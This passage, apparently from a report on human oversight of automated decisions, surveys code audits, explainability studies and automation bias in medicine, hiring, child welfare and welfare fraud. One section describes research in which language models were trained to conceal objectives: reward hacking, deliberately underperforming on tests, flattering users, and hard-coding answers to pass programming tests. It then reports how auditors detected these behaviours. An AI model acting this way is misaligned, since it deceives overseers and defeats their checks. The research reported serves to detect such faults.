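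The difference between the two programs suggests that an inspector with limited time should compare the code with the developers' description of their method. FST's makers had described theirs in public, so a reader could look for places where the code departed from it, which is a narrower task than understanding every line. Change logs and bug reports narrow the search further because they show which parts the developers altered after testing.

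### A flaw that no test would have shown

A new Swiss internet voting system produced correct results in every honest run but still contained a serious flaw. Swiss Post, the national postal company, published the source code in February 2019. The Spanish company Scytl had developed the system, and specialists had already examined it as part of the official process. Within weeks, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague reported in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (2019) that someone running part of the system could change votes and still produce a proof that the count was honest. Other researchers found the same flaw independently.

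A series of servers shuffles and re-encrypts the votes so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter. Each server must then prove mathematically that it did not replace any votes. The proof uses commitments, in which the server fixes a value in advance without revealing it and should be unable to change it afterwards.

In a simplified form, a server commits to a value m by choosing a random number r and publishing

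C = gᵐ × hʳ

where g and h are public numbers and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. This is secure only if nobody knows the number x for which h = gˣ. Anyone who knows x can choose a different value m′ and calculate r′ = r + (m − m′)/x, which gives exactly the same C. The envelope now appears to have contained m′ all along.

The Swiss code let a server generate these public numbers without requiring proof that it did not know x. A dishonest operator could therefore keep x, replace votes and pass verification. Lewis and her colleagues concluded that no change to the checking procedure could detect this manipulation afterwards, because the false proof is as valid as a true one.

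An election official could have run a million test votes through the system and found every total correct. Recounting the shuffled votes would have confirmed the altered result. Finding the flaw required someone who could read the code and knew what the cryptographic proof required of it. An ordinary programmer might have missed the flaw because the code looked like a routine for picking random numbers.

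Swiss Post pointed out that an attacker would have needed control of its secure systems and help from insiders. It also said that experts had identified the error in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. If so, the earlier reviewers had found the error, and the failure was in checking that it had been fixed. Researchers then reported another flaw in the version some cantons were already using, and Swiss Post withdrew that version from the vote in May 2019.

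Publication let people with rare knowledge volunteer as inspectors. Few benefit programs would attract such volunteers, since the faults in those programs offer little of interest to a cryptography researcher.

### What Italian courts asked for

In Italy, teachers went to court over software that assigned them to schools across the country. A regional court, the TAR Lazio, ordered the release of the source code in 2017. Noto La Diega (2018), in *Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making*, calls it the first known case of a court doing so under a right of access to information. The court treated the algorithm as a digital administrative act, so citizens could ask to see it as they could a written decision.

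Two years later Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on a complaint from teachers who had received posts in distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got better ones. Such a complaint starts from a plausibility check. The teachers could see that the outcome didn't fit the ranking, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was bad data, a coding error or a rule that nobody had explained to them.

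Biber (2024) reports in *Between Humans and Machines* that the judges described such algorithms as multidisciplinary, requiring technical, computing and statistical skills as well as legal ones. They still required the ministry to accompany the technical formula with an explanation that translated it into the underlying legal rule, in terms that citizens and judges could understand. The teachers won because the ministry could not show how the software had allocated the places.

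A teacher can compare an explanation of the rule with the law and may find a specification error. Checking whether the program follows that explanation requires the code or a good set of tests. New York's program did not follow its published explanation.

Courts elsewhere in Europe have also granted access to code. Biber describes a case in Trelleborg, a Swedish municipality that automates some welfare decisions. The municipality claimed that its code was a trade secret, but after a journalist appealed, a court held that it was a public document. Anyone may now ask to read it, though a claimant who can't program would still need someone else to find any errors.

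### AI tools as reviewers and as authors

AI tools could make inspection easier by reading far more code than a person can. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, teams' automated systems searched widely used open-source software for security flaws. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones. Such tools make 170,000 lines less of an obstacle, at least for familiar types of fault. A missing £20 threshold is harder for them to detect, because the code runs normally and is wrong only under a benefit rule that the tool must also have.

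In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science* (2025), Abel Brodeur and colleagues tested whether such a tool makes a human inspector better. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce the results of published social science articles and looked for errors in the data and code. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant and some had to let it do most of the work.

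Teams with an AI assistant reproduced results about as often as teams without one, but found an average of 0.7 fewer serious errors per team. Teams that let the AI lead found 1.1 fewer than the human-only teams. The experiment used versions of ChatGPT from 2024, which later systems have far surpassed, so the sizes of these gaps are out of date. The result is still a reason to measure the person and the tool together, because a tool that finds many errors by itself may also lead the person using it to look less closely.

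AI also produces much more code for people to inspect. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

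By the end of the period, AI tools had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests, according to the company's own labels. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
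|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Automated AI review | about 19 per cent | about 84 per cent |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39 per cent | about 21 per cent |
| Human approval without comment | about 50 per cent | about 50 per cent |

Almost a third of the changes therefore had no human reviewer. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved twice as many as before. The records don't show whether a reviewer who approved a change without comment had read it carefully and found nothing wrong or had only glanced at it.

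He and colleagues found little sign of damage. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that the measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. FST's hidden function would not have shown up in these measures while the laboratory was still using it.

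The company paid for unlimited AI tools and encouraged their use, so other organisations may have changed less. The study also did not measure how many faults the automated reviewers caught. If similar models write and review the code, they may share blind spots, as programs written by the same model did in Nogueira and colleagues' tests. An organisation can check for this by planting known faults in a few pull requests and counting how many the automated reviewer catches, how many the human catches, and how many both miss.

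## Can a reviewer find errors inside a trained model?

In the faulty benefit program, a reader could point to the place where the £20 threshold was missing. A trained model runs on code too, but that code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it would look the same whether the model was excellent or useless. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers fitted during training. A developer can print out every weight, but no statute or specification sets their correct values, so a reader has nothing to compare them with.

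Reading the weights can still help if there are only a few. In a fraud model that only adds up 20 weighted facts, a benefits officer might notice that living in a certain district counts as more suspicious than a missing payslip. But a weight that looks wrong may be right. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of apartment prices that lowers its estimate for every extra room. The negative weight allows for the overlap between the total number of rooms and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, which the model counts separately.

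A single weight in a large model means very little on its own, and Llama 3.3 70B, a language model made by Meta, has about 70 billion of them. Reviewers therefore rely on summaries of what the model does. A common one is feature attribution, which scores how much each input moved the result. Software can also retrieve past cases that resemble the one under review, or those that most influenced the model's answer. Researchers also have tools for reading a model's internal representations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output.

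### A faithful explanation of a wrong score

Take the honest claimant to whom the fraud model gives a score of 0.8. The claimant has recently moved house and returned a form late. Suppose the developers vary these two facts, leave the rest of the file alone and get these scores:

| | Form on time | Form late |
|---|---|---|
| No recent move | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Recent move | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Together the two facts raise the score by 0.7. To divide this between them, developers often use the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the facts in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. If the move comes first, it raises the score by 0.2, from 0.1 to 0.3. If it comes after the late form, it raises the score by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8. The attributions are

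move: ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.4

late form: ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.3

Adding these values to the starting score of 0.1 gives 0.8. With 20 facts there would be too many combinations to score, so software usually estimates the values.

These attributions describe the model correctly, but the claimant is honest. Perhaps the form was late because the office posted it to the old address. The attributions can't show that, because they cover only what the model did with the facts it had. But they may prompt a reviewer to ask about the move and the form, and the claimant's answer would then expose the error.

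The attributions also depend on the starting point the developers choose. Above, it was somebody who had not moved and whose form was on time. If the starting point is somebody who has also moved recently, the score starts at 0.3, the late form adds 0.5 and the move adds nothing. This explanation is just as correct, but it gives the reviewer no reason to ask about the move.

### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

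Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people correct a model's mistakes better when they can see how it works. In four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, participants estimated apartment prices in New York with a model's help. One version of the model used only two inputs:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version used eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all the apartments, so the researchers could attribute differences in participants' answers to how they had presented the model.

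The formula works reasonably well for ordinary apartments but badly for a small one with many bathrooms. One apartment in the test had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The formula gives $700,000 + $750,000 − $260,000 = $1,190,000, but it had sold for $649,000. The weights show the source of the excess, as the second bathroom alone adds $350,000. A participant had to know that a second bathroom adds much less than that to the price of a one-bedroom apartment to recognise the mistake.

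In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's output. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-input version's predictions. The experiment also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who did not. If the weights made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. On the two-bathroom apartment, people with any version of the model did worse than people with no model.

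A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the weights then made no difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. The researchers therefore suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, they showed some of the 800 participants a red message saying that the apartment was unusual. Seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference for people who received this warning, but it again made the others worse at correcting the model.

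The participants were members of the public judging prices in one neighbourhood, so a professional valuer might have noticed the bathrooms. But the weights did help the researchers, who saw from the formula that it overvalued bathrooms and chose apartments that it would misprice. They had time to study the whole model and think about where it would fail, whereas the participants had to price one apartment after another.

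### A hospital tag on an X-ray

A model can also be right for the wrong reason. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Such a model may do well in tests at one hospital and fail at the next. Its individual predictions may all look normal, so a reviewer would have to find out which cue the model is using.

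To test whether explanations reveal this, Adebayo and colleagues planted misleading cues in training images. In one test, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of every child in the youngest age group and trained a model to estimate bone age. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the group that had carried it in training more than 85 per cent of the time. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as cues, and trained other models to grade knee X-rays or identify dog breeds.

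Attributions for images are usually heat maps that mark the most important areas. When the researchers looked at X-rays with the tag, the faulty bone-age model's heat maps highlighted it, scoring between 0.65 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the tag's position. But the heat maps of a sound model that ignored the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a reviewer could easily have raised a false alarm. All the attribution methods performed poorly on the blurred background. When the researchers looked only at images without the planted cue, as someone who didn't suspect it might, none of the methods conclusively showed that the models were faulty.

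They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
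| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations became less enthusiastic about the faulty model but did not clearly reject it. Those who saw influential training images were just as lukewarm about the sound model. People rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and concept scores. A concept score measures how much a feature that the user names, such as a tag, affects the prediction, so someone has to think of the tag before the method can test for it.

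*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenged the general conclusion. It proposed a way to compare all types of explanation when nobody knows the cue in advance, and concluded that some types may be effective. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a reviewer still has to notice it.

### Newer tests with professionals and language models

Both of these studies are several years old and tested few professionals. The more recent *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases included real financial transactions. Reviewers saw the model's score, usually with a bar chart of Shapley values and a written list of reasons, and decided whether the case was risky. The researchers compared giving no explanation with giving one based on any of eight versions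 of the Shapley value, which differ in their starting point.

None of the eight explanations reliably improved reviewers' accuracy, though the estimates are imprecise enough that a modest benefit or harm remains possible. Three raised reviewers' confidence, increasing the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly half. The further the model's score was from the truth, the more often reviewers decided wrongly, with or without an explanation. The technical measures developers use to rate explanations did not predict which ones people would find clear. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software, so they had no obvious commercial reason to find that explanations don't help.

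Results from medicine support the same conclusion. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. When a biased model gave them predictions with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, reports that clinicians who received a wrong treatment recommendation with a brief justification did worse than clinicians who received no recommendation. Both results show that the explanations were not enough to protect clinicians from wrong advice. They do not prove that the explanations did harm, because the wrong advice alone could have caused the worse performance.

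Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a bar chart but may also be more persuasive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked users whether different explanations helped them understand how a model had reached its answer. Users gave the lowest ratings to the reasoning the model wrote out before answering, calling it helpful in 56.5 per cent of responses, and the highest to explanations generated separately afterwards. Users became worse at detecting wrong answers the more an explanation convinced them that the answer was right.

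Some explanations do better. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how they supported the AI system's verdict or its level of certainty. People who saw these explanations relied on wrong advice no more than people who saw none. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also compared explanations of verdicts and of certainty with no explanation. Some participants checked the explanations against the evidence, and one reported sometimes spotting errors in the AI's logic this way.

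A likely reason for the difference is that these readers had something to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help people outperform an AI system because they don't let people verify its answer. It adds that making errors easier to verify requires outside information suited to the subject. A benefits officer can verify little from the explanation "high risk because of a late form". If the explanation is "the form due on 3 May arrived on 20 May", the officer can check it against the post log and may discover that the office sent the form to the wrong address. But a system could select only the evidence that supports its answer, as *Show me the evidence* warns.

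### Searching a language model for a planted objective

Besides reading explanations, specialists can put thousands of questions to a model, study its training data or examine its internal numbers. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested what specialists can find by training a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective involved reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Four teams with different access to the model then tried to discover the objective without being told what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. It also mentions another exercise from 2025, in which asking questions and reading the answers was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

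Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that people can find a hidden fault in a large language model. But four teams are too few to establish which tools led to success, and nobody can repeat the search after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human investigators with an AI agent that could start each search without knowing the answer. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

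| Tools available to the agent | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5 per cent |
| Conversation, plus a second AI model writing varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0 per cent |
| Conversation, plus adjusting the model's internal numbers to make it more honest | 22.3 per cent |

The best tool worked entirely from outside the model. Tools that read or changed a model's internal numbers helped with some models, but on average they made the agent slightly worse at investigating the models trained most thoroughly in concealment. The adjustment for honesty often led models to report faults they didn't have, and the agent then wasted time investigating them.

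One internal tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. When the agent investigated a model that was unduly sceptical of AI regulation, the tool brought up features related to regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about those subjects. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 through conversation alone. Two of the outside tools, however, led to success in 15 of 16.

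In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easier than thinking of the right one. Adebayo and colleagues' participants had the same difficulty with misleading cues that nobody had told them about.

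The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and more capable models now exist, so the success rates are more useful for comparing tools than for predicting what an investigator could achieve today. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than faults that arise by accident, because the extra training changes only a small part of the model. Theoretical work suggests that some defects are undetectable by any feasible inspection.

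### What a caseworker can use

These investigators could test the model as often as they liked, and they were looking for a general tendency. A caseworker has only a fraud score and a few minutes per file, and must decide whether that particular score is wrong. If specialists found that a fraud model gives too much weight to recent house moves, the office would know that some movers' scores were too high but not which ones. Looking for such tendencies is part of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight.

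Specialists' findings can still help with individual cases. In the fourth apartment experiment, the researchers knew from the model's weights which apartments it would overprice, and a warning on those apartments helped participants correct the prices. A benefits office could attach a warning to the fraud score of anyone who has just moved. Such warnings would cover only weaknesses that specialists had already found, and caseworkers would still need claimants' records to tell which of the flagged scores were wrong.

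## How often do reviewers notice wrong outputs?

Caseworkers with so little time usually don't recalculate anything or examine the model. Most human review therefore consists of plausibility checks, which vary widely in how well they work. In two experiments, doctors who received wrong advice still reached the right answer in between a fifth and just under half of cases. Child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania seem to have done better in some respects, probably because they could see records that the software had misread.

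### Automation bias

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice. For example, a benefits officer stops a payment because of a fraud score of 0.8, even though a letter from the employer explains the apparent discrepancy. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem, such as an obvious contradiction in a file with a score of 0.1, because the software did not flag it.

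Some deference is reasonable. If a system is right in 95 per cent of cases and an officer alone is right in 80 per cent, an officer who always defers will make fewer mistakes than one who decides alone. But an officer who always defers adds nothing to the system's accuracy. A reviewer improves on the system only when it is wrong and the reviewer has the evidence to see the error, and those are the cases that automation bias affects.

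To measure the bias, researchers need to know what people thought before they saw the software's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes a measure of how often people abandon a correct first judgement for the software's wrong one. It also cites a 2017 meta-analysis that found wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgement 26 per cent more likely. If doctors working without the software would misjudge 20 cases in 100, wrong advice would raise that to about 25. Some individual experiments have found much larger effects.

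### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions attributed to a new AI product that did not exist. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

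| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The radiologists could see the mammograms, so missing records can't explain these errors.

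The table compares wrong suggestions with correct ones, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. A radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category also counts as having failed. The hit rate includes every wrong result the reviewer rejects, so it may have been somewhat higher than the figures in the last column.

Wrong advice may mislead people whether they think it came from a machine or a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. A junior colleague's draft decision might therefore mislead a benefits officer as much as a program's would, although a program can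 show the same mistake to every officer in the country.

The same paper also notes that automation bias increases with the complexity of verifying an output. An officer can check a date of birth against a passport in seconds. An officer who doubts a fraud score may have to request bank statements and wait for them, but can accept the score immediately.

### Doctors advised by a language model

A language model can support a wrong answer with a fluent argument and references. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how doctors handle such advice. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. They then saw the answer of an AI assistant called CORA, with citations to guidelines, textbooks or case reports, and judged whether each source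 supported CORA's answer. Finally, they could change their own answer.

With the assistant, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent to 82.6 per cent. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the assistant was useful on average.

The physicians' accuracy fell when CORA was wrong, which the average does not show. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians answered 48 of those 92 correctly (52 per cent) before they saw CORA's answer and 31 (34 per cent) afterwards. In the 44 cases where the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, the physician never found the right answer on the second attempt.

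The physicians' view of the citations made a large difference. The table covers the cases in which only one of the two was right.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77 per cent) | 17 of 50 (34 per cent) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35 per cent) | 23 of 25 (92 per cent) |

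The physicians had good reason to pay attention to citations. CORA was right on 93 per cent of the questions for which most raters found a supporting source, and on 66 per cent of the others. A doctor who trusts supported answers will usually be right, but will have little protection against a wrong answer that seems to have a source behind it. Some of the experiments on explanations suggest that evidence readers can check can help them verify an AI system's answer, but readers still have to judge whether the evidence supports the answer.

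The percentages in the bottom row are imprecise because they come from only 48 decisions in which a physician with a correct answer received wrong advice. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's wrong answer convincing may have been more willing to say that its source supported it. In that case, the physician's judgment of the citation would partly reflect the change of mind rather than explain it.

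*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI help.

### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also reject correct advice, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. An office that counts how often its reviewers disagree with the software can easily mistake such errors for vigilance.

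In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw an AI system's recommendation. Their initial diagnosis differed from the system's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the recommendation in 395 of those cases, and 379 of those diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 33 of those diagnoses were correct.

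How often a rejection was right depended on who made it. Professors were right in 11 of their 26 rejections and senior residents in 14 of 30. By subtraction, junior residents were right in 8 of 48, or one in six. Telling the juniors to disagree more often would probably have made their diagnoses worse.

Clinicians deferred to the AI even less in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial. A language model raised a red alert when it classified something in the clinician's notes as incorrect or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the outputs that came with these alerts and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 284 cases.

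Unlike in a benefits office, the software here was checking the person's work, and people may resist correction more than they resist a first suggestion. Still, the result shows that designers cannot assume that automation bias is constant across settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that it varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions.

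### Recommendations that discriminate

A recommendation can also be wrong because it disadvantages people of a certain sex or nationality. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct for this (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

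The researchers first had 528 members of the public do a timed addition task and decide how much borrowed money to return. They then trained models to predict who would do well at each task. A "generic" version included gender and nationality as inputs and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser degree. A "fair" version left out both inputs. The professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some received the generic model's grades, some received the fair model's and some received none. Each professional's pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

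The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, and showed them which characteristics its recommendations favoured. Participants still followed it as often as others followed the fair model. Without any AI, professionals had tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians.

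Yet the professionals often rejected the AI's recommendations. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion. But the professionals didn't reject the discriminatory system's recommendations any more often than the fair system's.

The payment scheme may have contributed. Most participants would have earned more by following either model than they did by making their own choices, so correcting for the bias might have cost them money. Real recruiters face a similar conflict if their employer rewards them only for performance. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants saw themselves as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer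 advice on when to override an AI system. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

The most favourable evidence comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to screen in a report of abuse or neglect, which means sending it for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to predict whether a child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. The tool shows a score from 1 to 20. If its prediction of removal reaches 18, it also labels the case a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

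Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some of the risk scores from incorrect facts about the family. The fault was discovered only some time after the launch. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the corrected data and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 reports on which workers had been free to decide.

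Workers often compensated for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of cases whose risk was underestimated and around 30 per cent of the others. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about as likely to be investigated when the displayed score was far too low as when it was correct.

The investigations suggest that these decisions were sound. Social workers offered services to more than half of the screened-in families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, compared with 15 per cent of other families in the same score range.

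By contrast, workers treated scores that were too high much like correct ones, except in the highest range. They screened in 66 per cent of all cases that carried the mandatory label and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. They therefore overrode mistaken labels more often (43 per cent) than correct ones (less than 34 per cent), but more than half of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation. Some of these investigations may have been justified anyway, since a family can need a visit without reaching the mandatory threshold.

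Besides seeing the score, the workers had heard the call and could open the administrative records, which still contained the correct facts where the tool had read a zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Most of the displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones.

The workers may never have noticed a wrong score. The same pattern would have appeared if they had judged each family from the call and the records and given the score only limited weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind its scores, though they might also have trusted those facts and stopped checking the original records. Workers' independent judgement protected many of the affected families, but it did not lead anyone to repair the database.

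### Wrong fraud findings in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and assess penalties. The system decided many cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

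| How the agency had reached the finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85 per cent |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44 per cent |

Some people also cite an error rate of 93 per cent. That figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

The table includes only cases that ended in a penalty, so the share of errors that investigators appear to have caught, about half, leaves out every case in which they cleared an innocent claimant.

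The investigators' hit rate could have been almost anything. Suppose that 85 of every 100 accusations referred to them were wrong, the same share as among the computer's own findings, and that they approved all 15 correct ones. Since 44 per cent of the accusations they approved were wrong, they must have approved about 12 wrong ones and caught the other 73, a hit rate of 86 per cent. Now suppose that the agency referred stronger cases to them, of which only 44 per cent were wrong. The same table would result if the investigators had caught no wrong accusations.

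Almost 10,000 fraud findings still stood after referral to an investigator but were overturned in the later review. Many of the claimants had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud.

The agency had explained such reversals a few months earlier in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), after reviewing 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement. In 72 per cent of the reversals, it had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the person had worked during weeks on benefit. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. Averaging was the same kind of specification error as in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Staff who accepted it as a valid method would have found the results plausible.

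In another 15 per cent of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. Reviewers may therefore notice a larger share of wrong outputs by telephoning claimants than by reading the files more closely.

### Three errors caught and 25 correct results rejected

Suppose a reviewer checks 500 decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than a minute for each, and 1 per cent of the decisions are wrong. The reviewer flags 60 per cent of the wrong decisions and 5 per cent of the correct ones, which would be respectable by the standards of the experiments above.

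Five of the 500 decisions are wrong, and the reviewer catches three of them:

0.60 × 5 = 3

The other 495 are correct, and the reviewer rejects about 25 of those:

0.05 × 495 = 24.75

Of roughly 28 rejections, three are right, or about one in nine. That proportion depends heavily on how common errors are, even if the reviewer's two rates stay the same.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions caught per day | Correct decisions rejected per day | Share of rejections that are right |
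|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 30 | 22.5 | 57 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 3 | 24.75 | 11 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.3 | about 25 | 1 per cent |

Whether the review helps depends on what the office does with the rejected cases. If a colleague recalculates all 28 from the original records, the office corrects three errors but does some extra work. If the reviewer just replaces each rejected result with a different one, the office ends the day with about 27 wrong decisions instead of the five it would have had without the review. Two of these are errors the reviewer missed, and about 25 are new.

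The low share of justified rejections also helps to explain why people miss rare errors more often than common ones. A reviewer who finds that eight out of nine objections were unnecessary will sensibly start to object less. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, shows what this costs. It assumes that every result looks more or less odd to the reviewer, who rejects those above some threshold. The oddness of correct results follows a bell curve. Wrong results follow a second curve of the same width, centred at a higher level. The distance between the two curves measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong results from correct ones:

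d = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. For the reviewer above, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d is about 1.9. Suppose the reviewer raises the threshold and rejects only 1 per cent of correct results. Since z(0.01) is −2.33, the new hit rate has a z of 1.9 − 2.33 = −0.43, which corresponds to 33 per cent. The reviewer now catches a third of the errors instead of 60 per cent, even though their ability to tell correct results from wrong ones has not changed.

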